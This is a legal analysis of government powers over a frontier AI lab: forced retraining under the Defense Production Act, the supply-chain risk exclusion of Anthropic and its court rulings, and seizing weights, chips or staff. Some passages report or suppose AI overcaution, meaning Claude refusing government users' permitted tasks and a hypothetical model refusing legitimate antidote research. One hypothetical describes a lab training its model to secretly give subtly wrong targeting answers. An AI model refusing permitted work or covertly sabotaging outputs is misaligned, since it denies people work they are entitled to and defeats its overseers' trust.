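1. Under the definitions that FindLaw reproduces, a technology counts as critical once the president designates it as essential to national defence. The president could designate frontier AI.
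2. A critical technology item means materials "directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology". Claude would arguably fit.
3. The Act's definition of services covers the development of a critical technology item, so retraining Claude would be a service.
4. Title I lets the president compel contracts for national defence and allocate services. He could therefore order the retraining.

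The first step is easy for the government because the president decides what is essential. The second is less certain because a court would have to treat a model as "materials". Most of the dispute is about the fourth, because it assumes the president can compel a service that the company does not perform.

Lawyers and agencies disagree about whether the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. Baker replies that if Congress had wanted that, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". His reading fits better with the major questions doctrine and with the default rule that companies may reject orders for services they don't perform.

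Even under Baker's reading, Anthropic could have difficulty because it had already built Claude Gov for national security customers. The government could argue that adapting Claude for defence work is exactly the service Anthropic provides. Anthropic would have to distinguish customising a model within its own limits from removing those limits. That distinction is sensible, but the case would be closer than for a lab that had never adapted a model for the military.

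Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of them, holding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers and does not itself authorise the government to compel production. The DPA does, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. But the Apple case shows that judges may still resist making a company build something at odds with its own product.

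Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to retrain a model would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to express values it rejects. Whether training a model is a form of expression is unsettled, as discussed in a later section on protected speech. The argument applies much better to retraining than to a change in contract terms, because retraining changes what the model will write.

The priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, so an order to Anthropic would not oblige any particular engineer to stay and carry it out. If researchers resigned in protest, the company might be unable to fulfil the order.

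### Handing over the weights

The government might instead demand a copy of the weights. It would then no longer depend on Anthropic for access, and its own engineers could try to remove the restrictions.

The allocation power is the most likely basis for such an order. If frontier AI is a critical technology, the weights are arguably materials derived from it. The president can allocate materials on whatever conditions seem necessary, and so could direct one copy of the weights to the Department of War. The government would also argue that Anthropic kept its own copy and could go on selling access, so the order harmed it less than losing a steel mill harmed the steel companies.

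Allocation makes sense when one person's use of something leaves less for others, as with aluminium or chips. A weight file is not scarce in this sense, which also weakens the government's case. The department would be acquiring something Anthropic has chosen not to sell, and the default rule about items not supplied applies more clearly here than to any change in the terms of service.

Officials might argue that Title VII lets them demand a model's weights, because weights are numbers and therefore information. Biden's order gives this little support, because it asked companies to report how they handled the weights, not to hand them over. The information power exists to help the government administer the Act, but a usable copy of the model would give it the company's main asset. Ball and Frazier thought the section could not support this kind of demand.

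The Act's history is probably the strongest objection. The original DPA had a Title II that let the government requisition property, and it was one of the two seizure statutes that Justice Black mentioned in *Youngstown*. Congress let that title lapse in 1953. A court would have to accept that Congress ended the express power to take property but kept the same power in the word "allocate". The major questions doctrine would also weigh against that reading. The company would also claim compensation for a taking, which a later section on seizure discusses.

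An order to keep the model running would be easier to defend because the government would be asking for an existing service and would not take possession of the weights. Claude Gov ran on partners' platforms, so officials could tell a cloud provider to keep hosting it for the military for a limited period. Anthropic would still dispute the terms of use.

### Why a threat may be enough

A company that received a formal order would have little time to test these arguments in court. The DPA carries criminal penalties for disobedience, so Bullock thinks Anthropic would have complied under protest and immediately asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. The government might get what it wanted before the court ruled. If it had demanded the model weights, a later court win for the company could not guarantee that every copy was deleted.

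Uncertainty about the law therefore helps the government even if its arguments are weak. Rozenshtein thinks the uncertainty may have been the point, since Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Baker similarly observes that the availability of a DPA power can be "sufficient leverage" for the government to get a result without using it.

The threat did not work on Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions. Hegseth then barred the company from defence work as a supply-chain risk.

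## Barring an AI supplier from government work

Hegseth barred Anthropic on 3 March 2026 under two statutes that define supply-chain risk differently, and the company had to challenge each in a different court. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September. The Department of War can therefore still keep Claude out of its own contracts, while an injunction blocks the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth announced on social media.

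### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed what became 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. A standard defence contract clause, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), reproduces the law's definition of supply chain risk, which requires that the danger come from "an adversary" who might tamper with a covered system. The Defense Department's 2012 instructions for using the power described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

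The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. § 4713, keeps much of this wording but replaces several of the most important terms. The comparison below draws on Lin's August ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026) and the D.C. Circuit's September opinion.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
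|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
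| What it protects | National security systems and items bought for them | Covered information technology more generally |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures "are not reasonably available". Under § 3252 the secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered.

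Suppose an American engineer at a US software firm, with no foreign ties, planned to wipe a military database out of spite. Section 4713 would apply because it covers sabotage by any person. To use § 3252, the government would first have to argue that the engineer counts as an adversary.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The department had used Claude since 2024 and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

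Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who was negotiating the contract, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that terms stricter than the law would give Anthropic "an operational veto", and that the company might disable or alter Claude during fighting. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and that the company had adopted an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic says Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that the company had no objection to that use, and the government did not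 dispute this.

The government's concern applies even if Anthropic is not malicious. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the only outside brief filed on the government's side in Washington. The brief argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a vendor able to "withhold, alter, or condition access" creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. A commander who relies on a tool has reason to care whether it will work.

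### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August, Lin ruled that Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and the formal designation under § 3252 were all retaliation for speech.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can then avoid liability by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The department argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the designation even if the company had said nothing in public.

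Lin gave two main reasons for rejecting that defence. First, the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised the company, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Second, the government had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless" of its contract, which implied that accepting the department's terms would not have removed the supposed risk. Lin also relied on the language of the announcements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and he published the punishment before his staff had prepared the legal findings.

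When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts apply a more lenient test, known as *Pickering* after a 1968 case, which balances the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that this test did not fit an order forbidding private companies to trade with each other, though she thought Anthropic would win under it too. She also said the department could choose another AI vendor. Anthropic's speech claim would have been much weaker if the department had only ended the contract, without the posts or the ban on contractors.

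Anthropic's due process claim concerned what the government must do before it labels a company a danger. The "stigma-plus" test requires a company to show both damage to its reputation and the loss of a legal right or status. Lin found that Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. The Fifth Amendment therefore entitled it to notice and a chance to reply before the decision, unless the government could show real urgency. Anthropic learned the factual case against it only after suing. An earlier reply could have corrected the department's central mistake, which was to believe that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use.

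Lin read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The department had also skipped most of the safeguards that Congress provided in place of a hearing. Its letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin noted news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

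### What "manipulate" means

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 designation. Anthropic argued that this statute, too, was about hostile actors. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed on 25 September. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the test became "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

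Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values and to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. The majority treated this training as control over the model's design, and a refusal as denying the user a function. The D.C. Circuit found the department's fears reasonable because Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and because a dispute over an overseas military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would do what they needed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

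The evidence of refusals is weaker than it sounds. The best-documented case involved researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Although the government had dropped its back-door claim, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Undisputed evidence in the California case showed that an update means training a replacement model, which the department tests before using. Testing reduces the risk but cannot cover every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical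 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding from its wording and legislative history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the department finds unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

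Henderson seems to have the better reading. If "manipulate" includes every way of controlling how a product works, the statute hardly needed to mention sabotage or malicious functions. Congress required an "adversary" in 2010 and accepted "any person" in 2018, and that change must have some purpose, but widening the class of people who might do harm does not show that Congress also meant to cover ordinary commercial conduct. The majority's strongest support is that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, perhaps because the others did not require malice.

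The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice of the exclusion and a fair chance to contest it afterwards. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain*, the court treated the department's failure to follow the statute's advance procedures as harmless error. On the speech claim, it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favours more regulation of AI.

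### How both rulings can stand

The rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The court held that motive is irrelevant under § 4713.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered the same officials and largely the same events. They differ partly because Lin reviewed two angry public announcements and a boycott with no statutory basis, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a formal exclusion from one department's supply chain. The judges also described Anthropic's speech differently. Katsas contrasted the contract dispute with the company's general support for regulation, which is easy to separate from that dispute. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the department's demands, which is much harder to separate. Her court is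 in a different federal circuit, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bind her.

Anthropic can therefore bid for work at civilian agencies, and contractors can do business with it, while the Department of War may exclude it from defence contracts. Neither ruling requires any agency to buy Claude.

The Washington case is still open. The department reaffirmed its designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition to challenge that decision (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). The court combined the two petitions and rejected both in September. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full court instead of three judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

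In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the government's claim that little is at stake looks weak, because the panel's reading of the law could apply to almost any software supplier.

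### A supplier that openly refuses a use

A company might sell mapping software to the army under a licence that forbids using it to choose targets. The software would still work well for targeting, and the company could not stop a soldier who ignored the licence.

As Lin reads § 3252, it does not cover this company, because an open refusal is neither covert nor hostile. The government would argue under § 4713 that the licence is a way to "control" the product's operation, and that refusing permission "denies" a function. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the decision may let agencies act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with agency operations.

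The mapping company would still have a better case than Anthropic did. The majority relied on restrictions inside Claude and on actual refusals, and the mapping software has neither. The company could also argue that declining to renew the licence and buying other maps is an obvious less intrusive measure for the army. In Anthropic's case, the department answered that ordinary purchasing decisions do not keep a supplier out of subcontracts. Lin replied that procurement rules already deal with subcontractors.

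### A supplier that trains refusals into its model

Suppose an AI lab accepts "all lawful uses" but trains its model to refuse help with nerve agents, and the model keeps refusing legitimate questions from a military laboratory developing antidotes.

On the majority's reading, the lab presents a supply-chain risk even though it agreed to every term the department wanted, because it has controlled the model's design in a way that denies the government a function. The same would be true of most AI companies, since safety training that produces refusals is common. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Under this reading, the definition does little to limit officials, and the lab's protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary, which judges review with considerable deference.

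Henderson's approach would distinguish this lab from one that promised full cooperation but secretly trained its model to give subtly wrong answers about targets. The second lab would be committing sabotage by deception, so § 4713 would apply even if its motives were patriotic. Under § 3252 the government would also have to show that the lab was an adversary, though hidden sabotage of a weapons system would be strong evidence of that. Officials could therefore act against the conduct they say they fear without treating every disclosed safety measure as a reason for exclusion.

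### A foreign supplier

Section 3252 fits a hostile foreign supplier best, but a company's nationality does not decide whether the section applies. An adversary could tamper with an innocent supplier's product, so the department might exclude a French model if it had evidence that a hostile intelligence service had infiltrated the developer. It could not use § 3252 to exclude the same model merely because the French company's licence banned autonomous weapons, though it probably could under the majority's reading of § 4713.

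The government could use either statute against a Chinese developer. Under § 3252, it would need some reason to think an adversary might subvert the model, such as the developer's ties to Chinese intelligence. Under § 4713, it could cite how the model answers or refuses certain questions, without proving who wanted that result. Federal limits aimed specifically at Chinese models rest on other powers.

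Foreign companies often lack due process rights, but a Chinese company won a due process ruling in the D.C. Circuit a month before Anthropic lost. The Department of Defense had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain contracts. According to Lin's order, the court held that Hesai had a protected interest in its status and that the government needed a specific reason for urgency to skip advance notice. The court left the label in place while the department reconsidered. The ruling makes it harder to justify the Anthropic panel's acceptance of notice after the event, especially for a domestic company with years of federal work.

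### How far the ban reaches

A designation under § 4713 lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and forbid subcontractors to use that supplier for the agency's work. It does not make the supplier's product illegal. An aircraft manufacturer might have to remove Claude from the maintenance software it delivers for a fighter jet, but it could keep using Claude to answer questions from airline customers. Section 3252 is narrower, covering national security systems and the technology bought for them. Its regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract.

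Hegseth's February order to contractors ignored these limits and would have stopped the aircraft manufacturer from using Claude anywhere. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no such power and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant the order. She declined because he had never withdrawn it.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers work that a contractor produced with Claude's help. If an engineer uses Claude to write part of a radar program, the finished code does not contain the model, but an official might still see a risk in it. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over such work. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products, or certify that they don't use them, only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement.

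A designation can also deter business well beyond its legal scope. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with the company. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The government replied that, according to news reports, Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the wider bans in March. But the § 4713 exclusion remained in force during those months, which suggests that losing defence contracts hurt the company much less than a boycott by every military contractor would have.

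Lin's injunction may not fully protect companies that keep working with Anthropic. The department has wide discretion over whom it hires, and she warned that it could enforce the boycott by quietly denying future contracts to firms that defied it. A contractor that lost a bid this way would struggle to prove the reason.

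## Seizing or moving an AI company's model, chips or staff

When the Department of War barred Anthropic from defence work, the company kept all its property. A government that wants a company's model, chips or staff has to take them or persuade the company to give them up. Strictly, nationalisation means that the state becomes the owner, or controlling owner, of a private business. Politicians and journalists use the word for many of these steps, but several of them leave ownership unchanged.

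| Form | What the government gets | What the company keeps | Nearest legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary control | Power to direct operations for a time | Ownership, and often its own managers | Section 706 of the Communications Act |
| Possession | Premises or equipment, which officials run | Ownership and a claim for rent | 50 U.S.C. § 3816; 10 U.S.C. § 4882 |
| Transfer of title | Permanent ownership | A claim for the full value | No current statute made for AI models |
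| Negotiated equity stake | Shares, with any votes attached to them | Everything else, on the agreed terms | The company's consent, and money from Congress |
| Secrecy order | A say over who may learn the secret | Ownership and, usually, use | Invention Secrecy Act; Atomic Energy Act |

The forms can overlap. Truman's 1952 order formally gave the government possession of the steel mills, but the companies' presidents kept running them, so the seizure amounted to temporary control.

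### Taking over a plant

The closest thing to a general seizure power is 50 U.S.C. § 3816, which Congress passed in 1948 as part of the law on the military draft. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president has to go through these steps:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials". Congress must have authorised their purchase "exclusively for the use of the armed forces".
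2. An agency orders them from a company that makes them or could readily convert to making them, and informs the company that the order rests on this section. For an order above $25 million, the government must first notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either House may veto it.
3. The company must give the order whatever precedence the president sets over its other work, and fill it on time.
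4. If the company refuses or fails, the president may take "immediate possession" of its plant and have an agency run it to produce the goods.
5. The government pays a fair price for the goods and rent for the plant.

Executives who wilfully refuse can go to prison for up to three years. The veto in step 2 is probably unenforceable, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single House cannot overturn executive action by its own vote. The notice and waiting requirements may still be valid.

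An AI model is awkward to order under this section because "articles or materials" describes shells and steel plate better than software. The general version of Claude, which anyone can subscribe to, would probably fail the test of exclusive military purchase. A special military version might pass if Congress had provided money for that purpose and civilian agencies were not sharing the model.

The section also limits what the president could seize to a "plant, mine, or other facility" of the company that refused. A data centre is plainly a facility, but AI labs often train and run their models in data centres that belong to cloud companies. If a lab refused an order, that would not allow officials to take a cloud provider's building. They would have to place a separate order with the provider, which could supply chips but has no right to sell the lab's model.

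A related statute, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*), is looser in some ways. The goods need only be "necessary supplies for the armed forces", and the president need not notify Congress. But the president can use it only "in time of war or when war is imminent", and here too the company must first refuse an order. The section does not define war, so the government might try to rely on an undeclared conflict.

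### Emergency control of radio and wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) has a much lower threshold. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, the president may close a radio station or let a federal department use and control it, with compensation for the owner. The power also covers any device that emits radio waves within a wide band of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

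Bullock and colleagues point out that many computers technically meet this description, although servers that send their data through optical fibre may not. They think presidents are unlikely to use the power on AI. A court would also see that Congress rewrote the section in 1951 to cover equipment that might help an enemy navigate, which has little to do with training a chatbot in a data centre.

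The president's separate power over wire communications looks more useful, because a data centre cannot serve anyone without its cables. But it requires a war or the threat of one, and it ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, or sooner if Congress decides. During the First World War the president had authority to take over wire and radio systems outright, but a report to the U.S. Congress on the bill that added the wire power noted that this authority was no longer in force.

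In wartime, a president could use the wire power to cut a lab off from its customers or take over its network connection. That might stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but the power would not obviously allow officials to copy the files on the lab's servers.

### Secrecy orders

A government that mainly feared a leak might prefer to order the lab to keep its work secret. The Invention Secrecy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, applies to patent applications. The patent commissioner shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and if an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The applicant can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation for damage caused by the order and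 for any government use of the invention.

An order lasts up to a year and the commissioner can renew it. One issued during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, which could be years. Bullock and colleagues note that the emergency President Barack Obama declared over cyberattacks in 2015 was still the legal basis for a rule on cloud providers that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

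A lab can stay outside the Act by not applying for a patent. It already keeps its model's weights secret and can do the same with its training methods. Even a lab under an order could probably keep selling remote access to the model, provided that customers could not learn the invention from using it.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" from the moment someone produces it, whether or not anyone has filed an application. People call such data "born secret". The attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

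Bullock and colleagues describe how officials might stretch this to AI. A capable model might work out weapons data from public sources, so the Energy Department could declare that any model failing certain safety tests can probably produce such data, and require a permit for it. Bullock and colleagues consider this somewhat unlikely without new legislation. Officials would struggle to show beforehand that a lab had "reason to believe" its model would be used against the United States, and the lab would also have a free speech argument, which a later section discusses. The Act fits best where a model has trained on classified warhead designs, and it does not cover a model whose main danger is hacking.

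Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a new law that would let agencies classify AI research. They argue that Congress would have to pass such a law.

### Using technology without permission

The government can sometimes use private technology without permission and pay for it later. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498 (*Patent and copyright cases*), a patent owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" if the government uses the patent without a licence. The rule also covers contractors working with the government's consent, and it applies to copyrights and chip layouts as well as patents. A chip designer therefore couldn't get an injunction to stop such a contractor from making its patented chip for the army.

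Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, and a lab's weights are mainly a trade secret. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated training process produces them, but it does protect the code that people write to run the model. Section 1498 also gives officials no power to enter a building and collect a file. It matters most once they have the file, because it could prevent the lab from using copyright law to stop them from running the code.

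### What the government owes for a copy

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The main case on taking information is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had to submit safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress then let the agency use one company's data to judge a competitor's application and release much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

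The Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. It relied on a definition of a trade secret as information a business uses that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't have it. The owner has to protect the secret and loses the property right by publishing it. Closed weights seem to fit this definition well, but a developer that has published its model's weights no longer has a trade secret in them for the government to take.

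Monsanto could still use its data after the EPA used it, but the Court found this "irrelevant" to the economic harm. A trade secret is valuable because others do not have it, so an owner can lose the property while still holding the file. A government that copied a lab's weights therefore could not defend itself just by pointing out that the lab still had them.

How much the government would owe is harder to say. Compensation normally depends on what the owner lost, regardless of what the government gained. A lab might earn $10 billion a year from a model, including $500 million from federal agencies. If only federal employees use the government's copy, the lab loses roughly $500 million a year for as long as the model stays useful. If officials give the copy to a competing lab, the loss could approach $10 billion a year.

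The government might argue that copying a model is not a taking if it keeps the copy to itself, since no competitor gains anything. The Court's emphasis on competitive advantage gives this argument some support. But the Court also held that an owner loses the property once "others are allowed to use those data", and the government is a large customer that would no longer need to buy from the lab. The lab probably has the better argument that it is owed something, though the government has a decent argument that the sum is small.

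*Monsanto* is less helpful to a lab that wants to stop the copying. Courts will not block a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, and the Court treated almost any public purpose as public use. A lab that admits the government had authority will usually get only money, perhaps years later. To get an injunction, it must argue, as the steel companies did, that no law authorised the taking.

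### When a developer's interest begins

A lab probably acquires property in a model's weights during training, once it has a file that is secret and commercially valuable. The government might argue that an unfinished model does not qualify, because the definition of a trade secret in *Monsanto* refers to information "used in one's business". This argument seems weak, because the lab is using the unfinished file to build its next product.

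No federal law requires a licence to release a model, so a lab doesn't currently need a legal right to do so. If Congress created an approval system, courts would have to decide whether an applicant had any claim to approval, and when officials would start to owe it a fair procedure before refusing. Mark and Scher advise regulators to spell out what entitlement a lab has to develop a model, and when it begins.

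What a company could reasonably expect when it handed over information also matters. The Court in *Monsanto* divided the data by date of submission:

- **Before 22 October 1972**, no law promised that the EPA would keep the data confidential, so the company had no claim.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, a statute promised confidentiality for trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
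- **From 1 October 1978**, a new statute told companies in advance how the agency could use their data. Those who still submitted it had accepted the terms.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented about the oldest data, because a criminal law already forbade officials to reveal trade secrets without authority.

Labs that show models to officials under Trump's 2026 review order resemble Monsanto in the middle period, if their agreements promise confidentiality and limit how the government may use the model. An agency that kept a copy after testing and used it would break that promise. A future Congress could try to avoid this problem by requiring every lab to deposit its weights as a condition of approval, and announcing the requirement before the model was trained. But the government might still lose in court, because in a 2015 case about raisins the Supreme Court refused to treat permission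 to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit for which the government could demand property. The main question would be whether a frontier model is more like Monsanto's pesticides or like raisins.

### An order to copy the weights

If the president ordered the Department of War to copy a lab's newest weights to a federal server, none of these statutes would clearly support the order. Section 3816 lets officials operate a plant after a company refuses to fill a government order, but copying a file is not operating a plant. Section 706 at most lets them control equipment in an emergency. The Defense Production Act's power to allocate materials is the most likely basis, but a weak one because Congress let the Act's requisition title lapse.

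The lab would argue that the order falls in Justice Jackson's category of acts that Congress opposes. Congress has written several seizure powers and attached conditions to each, and the president would be ignoring all of them. The government would reply that Congress never considered copying, which leaves the business running and the owner in charge, so the order belongs in the "zone of twilight" where Congress is silent. *Monsanto* weakens this reply because the Court treated the loss of exclusive possession as the injury.

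A judge would therefore probably grant an injunction, but it might come too late, because officials could copy the weights before the hearing. Criminal trade secret law would still discourage individual officials from passing the weights to a competitor.

### An order to put the lab under federal management

This order looks most like Truman's, and section 3816 gives a president a lawful way to do part of it. For example, the Department of War could order a $300 million model built only for the armed forces, notify the committees and wait 60 days, not counting long recesses. If the lab then refused the order, the president could take possession of the lab's own data centre and have an agency run it. Jackson would have considered the president's power strongest here because Congress had authorised the seizure, although the lab could still dispute whether a model is an "article".

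"Management" would give the government less control than the word suggests. Officials could use the facility to produce the military's model, but nothing in the section lets them dismiss the lab's board, decide when it releases consumer products or redirect the rest of its research. A president who took over the whole company to speed up or slow down AI development would be bypassing the conditions, as Truman did, and would probably lose in court for the same reason.

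### An order to move the cluster and staff

A president might instead want to move the lab's training cluster and engineers into a national laboratory under military security. Chips are easier to move than staff, but there is little legal authority even for moving chips. Section 3816 allows the government to run a plant but does not mention dismantling it. Section 706 mentions the removal of "apparatus and equipment", but only from radio stations, navigational devices and wire facilities.

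Placing a priority order for new chips, which the chipmaker would have to deliver to the federal site ahead of other customers, would be legally simpler than taking the lab's chips. But jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that chip orders take months or years to fill, while a government could repurpose existing capacity within weeks if the receiving lab could use it.

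The president would find it harder to take an AI company's staff than its model or chips. The Defense Production Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, and section 3816 lets the president seize facilities but not the people who work in them. Congress ended the power to draft people into the armed forces in 1973, so conscripting engineers would need a new law. The president could offer them jobs, but they could refuse.

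A secure site might also exclude staff who were willing to go. In a letter of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A lab that moved onto a classified site under similar rules would lose its foreign researchers' work on its best models.

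### What weights are worth without the lab

Jhallard calls a model that the government obtains by force "a depreciating asset". In the essay's imagined dispute, the military's copy falls behind the best closed models within three months, and within a year it risks falling behind models that skilled hobbyists can run at home. The essay puts American labs' lead over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026. If that lead held, the best Chinese models would match weights seized on their release day about seven months later, unless somebody improved the seized weights.

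Improving frontier models takes people who are hard to replace. The process for making steel is well understood, whereas jhallard describes AI training runs that fail for reasons nobody understands and decisions made on instinct under time pressure. Much of what a lab knows is not written down. Researchers can also change employers easily, since California does not enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are rich enough to quit on principle. Meta hired top researchers from other labs with packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, by jhallard's account, still had not regained a place among the leading labs.

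The essay also explains why a lab that kept its staff might still decline under government control. Customers' use of a model produces data for training the next one, revenue helps the lab raise money for chips, and good coding models speed up the lab's own research. Jhallard imagines a lab that the government forces to remove a model's refusals. Three or four senior researchers resign, the job takes twice as long as usual, investors price in political risk, and customers gradually leave. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

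This is a thought experiment by someone with inside experience, so it is better evidence about how labs work than about what a government takeover would do. It also assumes that the government needs the most advanced models. Jhallard concedes that reliability matters more for some military uses, and a model that can break into today's networks would be worth having even if a better one appeared in six months. Seizure might also become more attractive as AI does more of the research, because a government with strong coding models and enough chips would need fewer of the lab's engineers to build a successor.

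### Bringing weights or chips home

Some of an American lab's chips and weights may be in data centres abroad, where US officials cannot simply collect them. The government could arrange for their return in advance by attaching a condition to an export licence. There is no well-known example of a recall condition for AI, so the legal argument is untested, but it might work like this:

1. A lab needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send advanced chips, or a controlled model, to a data centre in another country.
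2. The department grants it on condition that the lab keeps ownership of the chips, stores the weights in encrypted form, and ships the chips home and deletes the weights if the department demands it.
3. The lab accepts, and writes matching terms into its contract with the data centre.
4. If relations with the host country worsen, the department makes its demand. A lab that ignores it has broken its licence and faces penalties in the United States.

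This avoids much of the difficulty with seizure, because officials never enter a foreign building and the duty falls on a company they can punish at home. The lab would also struggle to argue that the recall is a taking because, like Monsanto after 1978, it knew the terms when it chose to go ahead. It could still argue that a condition went beyond what export law allows, or that the department had no good reason for the demand.

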